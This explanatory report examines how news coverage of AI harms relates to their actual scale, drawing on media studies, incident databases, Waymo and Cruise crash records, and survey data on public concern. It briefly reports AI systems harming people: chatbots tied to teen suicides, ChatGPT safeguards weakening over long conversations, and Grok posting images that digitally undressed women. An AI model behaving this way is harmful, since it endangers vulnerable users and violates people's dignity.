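Researchers know much more about news coverage of AI harms than about the harms themselves. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with about 1.2 million links to English-language articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, and could download 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then identified the articles that described an effect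 of AI and summarized the negative effects. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles, about 38% of those downloaded.

Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal and other rights, unsafe content, effects on people's thinking, threats to human existence and damage to the environment. Some of these have not happened, and others, such as job losses, are not consumer AI harms. The sample also leaves out almost three-quarters of the eligible articles because of paywalls, registration pages and dead links, so major newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

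A second study by the same researchers is more useful here because it sorted risks by the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 31,252 articles from 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most prominent, while risks from human-computer interaction got much less attention. That category includes relying on AI too heavily and becoming emotionally dependent on it, as Megan Garcia said her son did.

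The articles end in October 2024, the month Garcia sued. When Sewell Setzer downloaded Character.AI, grew attached to a chatbot and died, newspapers were paying relatively little attention to the kind of risk his case made famous. If the study were repeated with articles from 2025 and 2026, that risk would probably rank higher. A higher ranking alone would not mean that chatbots had become more dangerous, since Juliana Peralta's death in 2023 did not become news at the time.

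Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. Their readers live in the same country with the same AI products, so at least one side's coverage cannot be proportional to the harm, if harm is measured in one unit. The study does not show which side's. Differences between countries are weaker evidence, because the harms themselves may differ.

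*The guarded engagement loop* reports that a large study of AI headlines around the world found most were neutral in tone, although negative ones outnumbered positive ones. In richer countries, about 24% of headlines were negative. This research shows little sign of constant panic in the press, but tone is weak evidence of whether coverage matches the size of the harm. A newspaper could report every chatbot death in neutral language and still ignore a harm that kills far more people.

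### Why incident databases cannot serve as the baseline

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development provides an independent list of real incidents to compare with these articles, because both rely on news reports, as Allaham and colleagues point out.

Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles that the AI Incident Database linked to 529 incidents, about five per incident. If two harms each hurt 1,000 people, but reporters heard about 100 cases of one and 10 of the other, the database would contain only those 110 cases. At five articles per case, the first harm would get 500 articles and the second would get 50.

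| Invented example | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases in the database | 100 | 10 |
| Articles | 500 | 50 |
| Attention ratio, with database cases as the burden | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attention ratio, with people hurt as the burden | 1.8 | 0.18 |

By the database, coverage is perfectly proportional. In fact Harm A gets ten times as much coverage as Harm B for the same damage.

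More elaborate analysis does not remove the problem. *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extracted AI risk events from news reports, organized them in a database and used machine learning to look for factors that might explain their characteristics. A factor found this way could cause the harm or make reporters more likely to cover it. The six-country study has the same weakness in milder form, because some of its search terms came from articles in the AI Incident Database.

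The databases are still useful for other purposes. A single documented case proves that a failure can happen, and engineers can learn from how it happened. Researchers could also use the databases to study why some incidents got fifty articles and others one, as long as they didn't treat the number of incidents as the number of victims.

### What two decades of risk news looked like

Most research on amplification starts with a hazard that became famous, such as swine flu, and traces how that happened. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, tried to examine the ordinary news around such events. They searched 17 national American outlets for articles published from January 2000 to July 2021 that contained "risk" and at least one related term, such as "hazard" or "threat". Removing duplicates and irrelevant topics left 271,854 articles. Software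 grouped these by the words they used, and the researchers sorted the groups into seven categories.

To find signal events, they removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends, then looked for days with unusually heavy coverage and found 237. A signal event needed at least two such days within 30 days, a story connecting them and at least 15 articles about it on each day. Only 14 events qualified. Their coverage lasted 40 days on average, ranging from two days to 169.

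The 14 events accounted for about 3% of the articles. The rest were routine news about crime, illness, investments, sports injuries and much else. A study of only famous scandals, including those involving AI, therefore covers a small and unusual part of what the press reports about risk.

Bryce and colleagues' list of signal events allows a rough comparison of coverage with harm, though they did not make one themselves. The list includes the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which killed seven astronauts in 2003, and the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. The drug safety researcher David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The swine flu outbreak of 2009 did not qualify, even though the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that it killed about 12,000 Americans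 in its first year.

The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because an event stands out more easily in a category with little coverage, like technology, than in one with a lot, like health. The minimum of 15 articles a day only partly corrects for this. But the difference in deaths is more than a thousandfold, which is too large for this effect to explain.

Technology accounted for only 6% of risk news, and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* was its only signal event. Data breaches at Yahoo, Equifax and other companies got more moderate attention. The Yahoo breach affected three billion accounts and the Equifax breach about 147 million people, so both were enormous if harm is measured by the number of people affected. The coverage figures predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how much coverage AI gets now.

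#### Crowding out

COVID-19 increased total risk news by 72%, and coverage of the pandemic spread into news categories that rarely include disease. Articles about job security rose by 255%, and the entertainment category had its only signal event when the pandemic shut down sports and shows. Other health risks, including the opioid crisis and risks to women's health, got less attention. Bryce and colleagues believe they were the first to show this effect with data on risk news.

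Opioid overdoses killed about 50,000 Americans in 2019 and nearly 69,000 in 2020, yet news coverage of the crisis fell. Editors had a bigger story to cover, which was enough to reduce coverage even without companies suppressing the story or readers losing interest.

Economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) found similar competition in coverage of natural disasters. They examined whether American television networks covered each of about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. They calculated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage. Disasters were also less likely to be covered when other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, were taking up airtime.

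AI harms must compete for coverage in the same way. A serious fault that a company discloses during an election or a war may get little coverage, however much harm it did. AI stories could also crowd each other out, so that a month of articles about one chatbot lawsuit leaves less space for tenant screening. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the method of Bryce and colleagues would suit it well. The main change would be adding the local papers and social media that their sample left out.

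### How newsrooms choose stories

Editors choose stories by what journalism textbooks call news values, which include prominent people, human interest, conflict, timeliness and closeness to the audience. They have never tried to allocate space by how much harm something causes. The lawsuit over Setzer's death had nearly all of these values, while a wrong answer about chest pain has none until somebody links it to a particular patient.

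A research program that Britain's Environment Agency summarized in 2002 found that a risk became a big news story only when it affected the interests of many people, someone was to blame, and the story aroused emotion. Radon affects many people, but nobody is to blame for it. Wrong medical advice from chatbots also affects many people, and they can blame well-known companies for it, but it rarely produces a case that arouses emotion.

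The same program found that journalists quickly fit a new risk into a template from earlier stories. Once reporters had written about Setzer, they knew how to structure a story about a chatbot suicide and what to ask the next family. This can mislead readers, as Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier (1995) showed. After a spectacular event, German newspapers reported more events of the same kind even when no more were happening.

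#### Lawsuits and press releases

Reporters also need material they can use before a deadline. A legal complaint is a public document with names, dates and quotations, and its filing gives them a reason to publish that day. American law generally protects an accurate report of a court document even if its accusations are false, so the story carries less legal risk than one based on interviews alone. These advantages favor harms that lead to lawsuits. Millions of small overcharges might do more damage than one wrongful death, but a reporter would have to find the victims, collect the evidence and defend an estimate of the total harm. One journalist told Freethink that competition in the industry discourages in-depth or nuanced reporting of any kind.

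Company announcements are just as convenient for journalists to cover. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organizations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

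*Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) described AI in Canada as a "cold controversy". Researchers argued about its dangers, but the established news media mostly emphasized its benefits and economic potential. An article for general readers, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), connected this coverage with official enthusiasm. The government had launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and committed more than $1 billion to AI.

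Both findings concern a period before most people had used a chatbot, and coverage has become more critical since. But the routine that produced flattering articles in 2018 could also produce alarming ones in 2025, because a wrongful-death complaint, like a press release, arrives on a known date, with quotations, from someone who wants publicity. A harm that nobody publicizes through a press release or a lawsuit is likely to go unreported, even if every journalist is honest and well informed.

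This makes it hard to separate the rival explanations by studying news content. Newsrooms routinely favor vivid cases, and lawyers and companies know how to supply what newsrooms want. The same routines also bring some useful information into coverage, since a legal complaint may contain internal records that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The attention ratio in three units

Even if reliable figures on harm existed, the answer would depend on the unit used to measure it. The following table uses invented numbers for three harms in one country in one year. "Chatbot crises" are cases in which a conversation contributed to self-harm or a breakdown. The deaths from fraud are suicides of people who had lost their savings.

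| Invented figures | Articles | Deaths | Money lost | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot crises | 600 | 40 | $10 million | 20,000 |
| AI-assisted fraud | 300 | 10 | $900 million | 80,000 |
| Wrong medical advice | 100 | 150 | $90 million | 900,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | $1 billion | 1,000,000 |

Chatbot crises have 60% of the articles and 20% of the deaths, so their attention ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

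| Attention ratio | By deaths | By money lost | By people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot crises | 3.0 | 60 | 30 |
| AI-assisted fraud | 6.0 | 0.33 | 3.8 |
| Wrong medical advice | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Each column gives a different ranking. Fraud is the most heavily covered of the three relative to deaths and the most neglected relative to money. Medical advice looks badly neglected relative to deaths or people affected, but it gets about its fair share of coverage relative to money. An advocate for any of these causes could argue for more coverage of it, or less coverage of a rival, by choosing a suitable column, without misstating any numbers.

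One could combine deaths and financial losses by putting a price on life, as governments do when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at a little over $13 million. At $13 million each, the deaths in the table are worth $520 million, $130 million and $1.95 billion. Adding the money lost gives a total burden of $3.6 billion and attention ratios of about 4.1 for chatbot crises, 1.0 for fraud and 0.18 for medical advice. This gives a single ranking, but only for readers who accept the price. It also leaves out any harm that nobody has priced, such as the humiliation of a schoolgirl in a deepfake.

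Measurement error can matter as much as the choice of unit. Deaths from wrong medical advice are the least certain figure in the example, because doctors seldom learn that a patient consulted a chatbot. If the real number were 15 instead of 150, total deaths would fall to 65, and chatbot crises would account for 62% of them. Their attention ratio would drop from 3.0 to just under 1.0, which is almost exactly proportional, even though neither those deaths nor their coverage had changed. Showing that the press gives a visible harm too much attention relative to the others therefore requires measuring the hidden ones.

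### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis offer the best real test because their crashes and mileage are recorded independently of news coverage. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report many crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver. Researchers can use these records to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities.

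By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's calculations, they had about 90% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and about 80% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An earlier version of this analysis, which Waymo staff published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

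Waymo has a stake in these results. Its researchers also had to estimate the human crash rate, because drivers do not report every crash to the police. But the crash reports are public, so others can repeat the work. The insurer Swiss Re, in a study with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. It found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have generated.

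Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles, or about 1.5 per 127 million. A fleet as deadly as the national average would have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without a death. By late 2025, Waymo cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him.

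#### Coverage of single crashes

The most famous crash happened in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. News organizations around the world reported it. More than 6,000 other pedestrians died on American roads that year, and most of their deaths got a short item in the local news or no coverage.

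Herzberg's death was one of about 6,300 American pedestrian deaths that year, or 0.016%. As an illustration, if only 1% of American articles about pedestrian deaths that year were about her, her attention ratio would be about 63.

Counting miles gives a different picture. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles, and a fleet as safe as average American drivers would have had only about a 3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. Several companies were testing cars, so the chance that one of them would have such a crash was higher, but people who took the death as a warning had some statistical support. Investigators later found that the car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but had not recognized her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone.

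In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Most of the national coverage was about Cruise, although the human driver had caused the first collision.

Cruise had published figures in which its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The scandal grew because the company was slow to tell people that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. It showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and California suspended its permits after officials said it had withheld the full story. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with the federal regulator. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The crash was one of tens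 of thousands that injured people on California's roads that year, but the coverage exposed the company's dishonesty, which crash rates don't measure.

Reporters still cover minor events involving Waymo, despite its much longer record. In October 2025 one of its cars killed KitKat, a well-known neighborhood cat who lived at a San Francisco corner store. The death became national news, and a city supervisor proposed letting local voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at what the company said was less than 6 miles an hour. The child had minor injuries, and the story spread nationwide within a week. Human drivers injure many children near schools every year without attracting reporters from outside the area.

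Some news stories about harmless incidents helped expose wider problems. In September 2025, a local television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. Nobody was hurt, but NHTSA cited media coverage when it opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin, Texas, then reported at least 19 similar violations. The incident led investigators to a fault that the whole fleet shared, and Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December.

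Novelty and the involvement of a well-known company explain how much coverage driverless taxis get better than injuries per mile do. If coverage followed injuries per mile, an injury caused by a Waymo would get about as much space as one caused by a human driver, and the fleet's low crash rate would get more coverage than the death of a cat. Reporters also have no victims to interview when a safer driver avoids a crash.

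These examples are all famous, however, so they cannot show how the press treats a typical driverless taxi crash. For a fairer test, researchers could take every crash in the regulator's reports, search for articles about it, and check whether crashes with worse injuries get more coverage. The worse crashes may get more, since Renn and colleagues found that coverage of 128 hazard events was roughly proportional to physical impact. Even then, the press could cover driverless taxi crashes far more than equally harmful crashes by human drivers.

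The records also have weaknesses. Tesla, which began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, has asked the regulator to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders can count the crashes but often cannot tell what happened.

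## Does coverage change what people believe about AI risks?

Heavy coverage of a single Waymo crash distorts the public's priorities only if it changes what people believe. Research on the news media describes three ways this could happen. Coverage can affect which issues people think are important (agenda-setting) and how they explain an issue, including whom they blame (framing). It also tends to raise people's estimates of the risk to society more than their estimates of the risk to themselves (impersonal impact). The evidence for all three is much older than ChatGPT, and few studies have tested them on AI.

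### Agenda-setting

In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues in the presidential campaign mattered most. They also measured how much attention the news media gave each issue, and found a correlation of 0.97 with the voters' answers. Their 1972 paper introduced the term "agenda-setting". But they compared only a handful of issues, and editors may have been covering what voters already cared about.

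In experiments published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested whether news coverage changes which problems people consider important. They secretly edited television newscasts and showed them to residents of New Haven, Connecticut, over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defense raised defense from sixth to second in their ranking of eight national problems. Extra stories about inflation had little effect, because viewers already considered it extremely important.

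In a larger experiment using real news, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Twitter posts about a subject rose by about 20% on the first day, and the additional posts over the week amounted to about 63% of a normal day's total. The press can therefore make people talk about a subject, although they may do so without worrying about it.

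*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, notes that research of this kind on AI is still limited. Audiences also influence what the media produce. A 2024 analysis of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI found that people were more likely to watch and comment on those that emphasized threats to society. Video makers who notice this have a reason to make more such videos, so a match between coverage and concern doesn't prove that coverage came first.

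#### Korean articles and the comments below them

*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) used the social amplification framework to compare what journalists and readers in South Korea wrote about generative AI. Kim and Jung collected 56,468 articles that 115 news outlets published on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten comments per article, choosing those with the most likes minus dislikes, for a total of 68,393 comments.

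Software then grouped the texts by topic. The largest topics in the articles were business uses of AI, robots, new products, chipmakers and the stock market. The largest topic in the comments was short selling (betting that a share price will fall), which many small Korean investors resent. Commenters also often discussed smartphones, the regulation of games, and losses from cryptocurrency. Kim and Jung concluded that the media had only a limited influence on what readers discussed.

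To compare the two groups' views of risk, they took a list of 22 risks from an earlier study, such as job losses, leaks of confidential data and hallucination. They converted the definition of each risk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a text, and did the same for the articles and comments in each topic. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

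A · B means multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results. |A| and |B| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors counted only the words "jobs" and "hackers". A definition that mentions jobs once would be (1, 0). A comment that mentions jobs three times and hackers once would be (3, 1), and its similarity to the definition would be 3 ÷ √10, or about 0.95. A comment that mentions jobs once and hackers three times would score about 0.32.

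The articles came closest to the definition of cybersecurity risk, with a score of 0.576, followed by misuse, at 0.558. The comments came closest to misuse, at 0.507, and industry disruption, at 0.506. The labor market was among the top five risks for the comments but not for the articles. Kim and Jung consider only scores of at least 0.5 meaningful, and just two of the comments' top five reach that.

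These scores are weak evidence about belief because they mostly measure vocabulary. "AI will destroy office jobs" and "AI will never destroy office jobs" use nearly the same words, so both could score highly on job losses. Journalists' formal style is also closer to that of the definitions, which could raise the articles' scores even if readers were just as worried.

The commenters are not typical of the public either, and the sample favors comments that other readers liked. Kim and Jung acknowledge that the news shapes the comments below it, since readers can only respond to published articles. To test agenda-setting, researchers would need to compare the opinions of similar people who had seen different amounts of coverage. The study does show that readers often use an article to discuss something else, such as their losses on Samsung shares.

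#### Whether stories of catastrophe distract from present harms

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often say the warnings distract from the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

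Participants in one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

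The table shows the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
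| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction from present harms was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not replicate it. Its result is consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

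But people can rate every risk as very worrying, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Bryce and colleagues found that COVID-19 pushed other health risks out of the news, which could happen even if no reader became less worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

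### Framing

Iyengar (1991) distinguished episodic news stories, which cover a particular case or event, from thematic stories, which cover general conditions and trends. In his experiments, people who watched an episodic story about poverty tended to hold poor people responsible for it, while those who watched a thematic story more often blamed society or the government. The size of the effect varied by issue.

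By this logic, a story about one teenager's death might lead people to blame the teenager or his parents. The stories about Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were episodic, but they came from lawsuits that blamed a company for each death. Reporters who repeated these accusations also gave readers an explanation for the deaths.

That explanation conflicts with how Americans usually think about AI, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute, which advises advocates on how to word their messages, found that people tend to see technology as objective and to blame harm on "bad actors" who misuse it rather than on the companies that make it. They also think mostly of chatbots and similar products, and often don't realize that scoring systems like the one that rejected Mary Louis cause some of the worst harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age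 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is consistent with the finding about misuse. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

FrameWorks tested other ways of talking about AI in survey experiments, focus groups and interviews. Explaining that AI learns from data people produce made participants less likely to think it was unbiased. Telling them that AI is not conscious made them less afraid that it would take over, but FrameWorks warned that this could backfire by making AI seem free of human error. Describing AI as an "amplifier" of society's biases only slightly increased their understanding that it could harm people of color. FrameWorks wants the public to support regulation, so it had a reason to emphasize messages that worked.

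Campaigners are also testing which harms to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when a message is about mental health, relationships or jobs instead of extinction. Some of the researchers work for organizations that want more public pressure for AI regulation. Even if they are right about messages written to persuade, the same may not be true of news stories, which usually also quote a company denying the accusation.

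Some people seem more susceptible to framing than others. Research reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) links a poor understanding of AI to greater susceptibility to negative coverage. It also finds that support for AI depends on how much people trust the media and on their conversations with others, which again suggests that coverage is only one of several influences.

### Impersonal impact

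Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook (1984) proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis after finding that news reports changed people's views of how serious a problem was for society more than their estimates of their own risk. This is plausibly because people know a lot about their own lives but depend on the news to learn about other people's. The experiment on carjacking stories fits the hypothesis, since the most extreme cases made readers think carjacking was a more serious national problem. Leslie Snyder and Ruby Rouse (1995), however, found that some kinds of media could also affect how people judged their personal risk of AIDS.

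Surveys about chatbots show a similar gap between how people see the risk to society and the risk to themselves. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 43% of American adults said they were very concerned that AI could make mental health problems worse, while only 6% had used AI for therapy and 14% had talked to it for companionship. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. In the YouGov survey, 59% said they definitely could not form a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, and another 18% said they probably could not.

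Most worried people must therefore be worried mainly about others. That is reasonable, because someone who never confides in a chatbot is in little danger from its replies. But their concern may not change how they use AI, and the people at greatest risk may not be the ones who are worried. A teenager who reads about a death and thinks "that could never happen to me" may keep using chatbots as before.

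### Concern before and after the Raine suit

YouGov asked its question about mental health in June 2025, two months before Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and again in spring 2026. The share of adults who were very concerned rose eight points, from 35% to 43%. The later survey had a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the earlier survey's was similar, a change of more than about six points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

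The rise was larger among adults under 30, but so was the rise in worry about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that many more young adults than before expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

| Survey question | Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI worsening mental health (YouGov) | All adults | 35% (June 2025) | 43% (spring 2026) |
| Very concerned about AI worsening mental health (YouGov) | Under 30 | 29% (June 2025) | 45% (spring 2026) |
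| Comfortable with an AI therapist (YouGov) | Under 30 | 23% (August 2025) | 37% (spring 2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce jobs (Gallup) | All adults | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce jobs (Gallup) | Ages 18 to 29 | 62% (2025) | 75% (2026) |

Young adults' concern about jobs rose by 13 points, almost as much as their concern about mental health, even though a lawsuit over a suicide is no reason to expect job losses. Much of the change may therefore reflect more negative views of AI in general. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also report rising concern in this age group. But in a separate YouGov poll (2026), Americans' views of AI's effect on the economy did not change significantly between September 2025 and February 2026.

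The third row of the table is the most surprising, because young adults became more worried about AI and mental health at about the same time as they became more comfortable with the idea of an AI therapist. Some may have thought that AI was dangerous for vulnerable people but fine for themselves, as the impersonal impact hypothesis predicts. Or some may have come to like chatbots while others came to fear them. Averages for the whole group can't distinguish between these explanations.

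Many other things happened between the two mental health surveys. Parents testified before the Senate, Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits, Grok publicly posted images that digitally undressed women, and more people formed opinions of chatbots by trying them. To isolate the effect of one case, a polling company would have to ask the same questions every week. It could ask about the harm in the news and about one that was not, such as unfair tenant screening. If concern about the first rose sharply after a lawsuit and concern about the second did not change, coverage of the lawsuit would be the most likely cause.

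By June 2026, people had a fairly negative view of chatbots as emotional support. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that month, and 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. Many people were unsure, so future coverage could influence them.

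Views of AI in general are also negative, and these broad concerns can't be traced to one lawsuit. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that question wording affected the size of the majority but not its direction. In Pew's version, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that most adults hold that view and that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

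Political groups have also responded differently to the same years of news. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If only the amount of coverage mattered, both groups should have become more worried. They may have followed different news outlets, or interpreted the same stories differently because of what their political leaders said about AI.

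### Warnings passed from person to person

Many people hear about a risk from a friend or a social media post and never read the original article. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, studied what happens to information as people retell it. They arranged 154 people, mostly young adults, in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person, who read only that message and wrote another. The articles were about nuclear energy, which people dread, in half the chains and food additives, which they dread less, in the other half.

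The messages changed quickly. In the nuclear chains, a statement had a 37% chance of disappearing at the next step and a 43% chance of being distorted. The messages also became more negative. Over the whole experiment, 74% of statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about food additives were negative. People passed on more negative messages when they had received more negative ones, and fewer when they already knew a lot about the subject.

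After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one branch, the sixth person read the previous message and the four original articles, while in the other they read only the message. Those who read the articles distorted fewer statements (20%, compared with 61% for those who did not). But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still much more negative than the first person's, even though the first person had read the same balanced articles.

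This suggests that correcting the facts may not restore the original balance once someone has heard a frightening version. But with only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the correction. Jagiello and Hills also conclude that messages about dreaded risks become negative faster, but the two topics did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how negativity grew along the chain. Participants' own sense of danger rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with a similar rise for both topics.

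The design isolates how people omit and change details when they retell a story in their own words, which is one part of what happens online. A chain about Raine's case could test whether people repeat his parents' accusation but drop OpenAI's reply that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. If they do, most people could end up with a one-sided story even when the original newspaper article was balanced.

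The chain experiment leaves out much of what happens on social media. Every participant had to write something, whereas most people who see a post don't share it. Each participant heard from one person, while a social media user may see hundreds of conflicting posts. Nobody could follow a link, read the replies or correct the writer. A repost also copies the original wording exactly, which prevents the gradual distortion that Jagiello and Hills measured. But users and algorithms affect which posts spread, and the most alarming ones may spread more even if nobody changes a word. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

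### Coverage that affects the hazard itself

For most hazards, such as radon, coverage changes how people respond but not the hazard itself. But reporting on suicide may lead to further suicides, as Kuran and Sunstein noted in their discussion of holiday news stories. In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips compared American suicide figures with front-page stories about suicide in *The New York Times* and found that suicides tended to rise after the stories appeared.

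A 2020 paper in the *BMJ* by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the results of 20 studies. Suicides were 13% more common in the one or two months after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method were 30% more common. General reporting on suicide had no clear association with later deaths. Setzer and Raine were not celebrities, so it is unlikely that every article about a chatbot death is dangerous.

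Teenagers may be more vulnerable, however. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2014) compared 48 American communities where several young people had died by suicide within a short period with similar communities where only one had. After the first death, newspapers in the communities with clusters published more stories about suicide, placed them more prominently and included more detail. This is only a correlation, and newspapers may have given more space to deaths that had already disturbed the community more.

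Some coverage may save lives. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a man who calls a crisis line and recovers. During the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the crisis line received about 9,900 more calls than expected, and there were about 245 fewer suicides than expected (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2021). Other events may have contributed, but the result is consistent with earlier research on stories about people who got through a crisis.

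The World Health Organization's guidelines for journalists draw on this research. They advise reporters not to describe the method, publish final messages, present suicide as the result of a single cause or give the story undue prominence. They also recommend telling readers where to get help.

Chatbot lawsuits make this advice hard to follow. A family suing a company has to argue that the product contributed to the death, and the last conversation may be its strongest evidence. Reporters can legally quote the complaint, including passages the guidelines advise leaving out. The early articles about Setzer opened with his final exchange with the chatbot, the kind of scene the guidelines warn against.

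Reporters can usually explain what went wrong without such details. A journalist can show that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation by saying how its replies changed, without describing how anyone died. Setzer's case is more difficult because the chatbot's failure was that it misread his hints about "coming home." A journalist could still describe the problem in general terms and leave the exact words to the court and engineers. Mentioning a person's other difficulties would also be more accurate than blaming the chatbot alone, particularly when the company disputes the cause.

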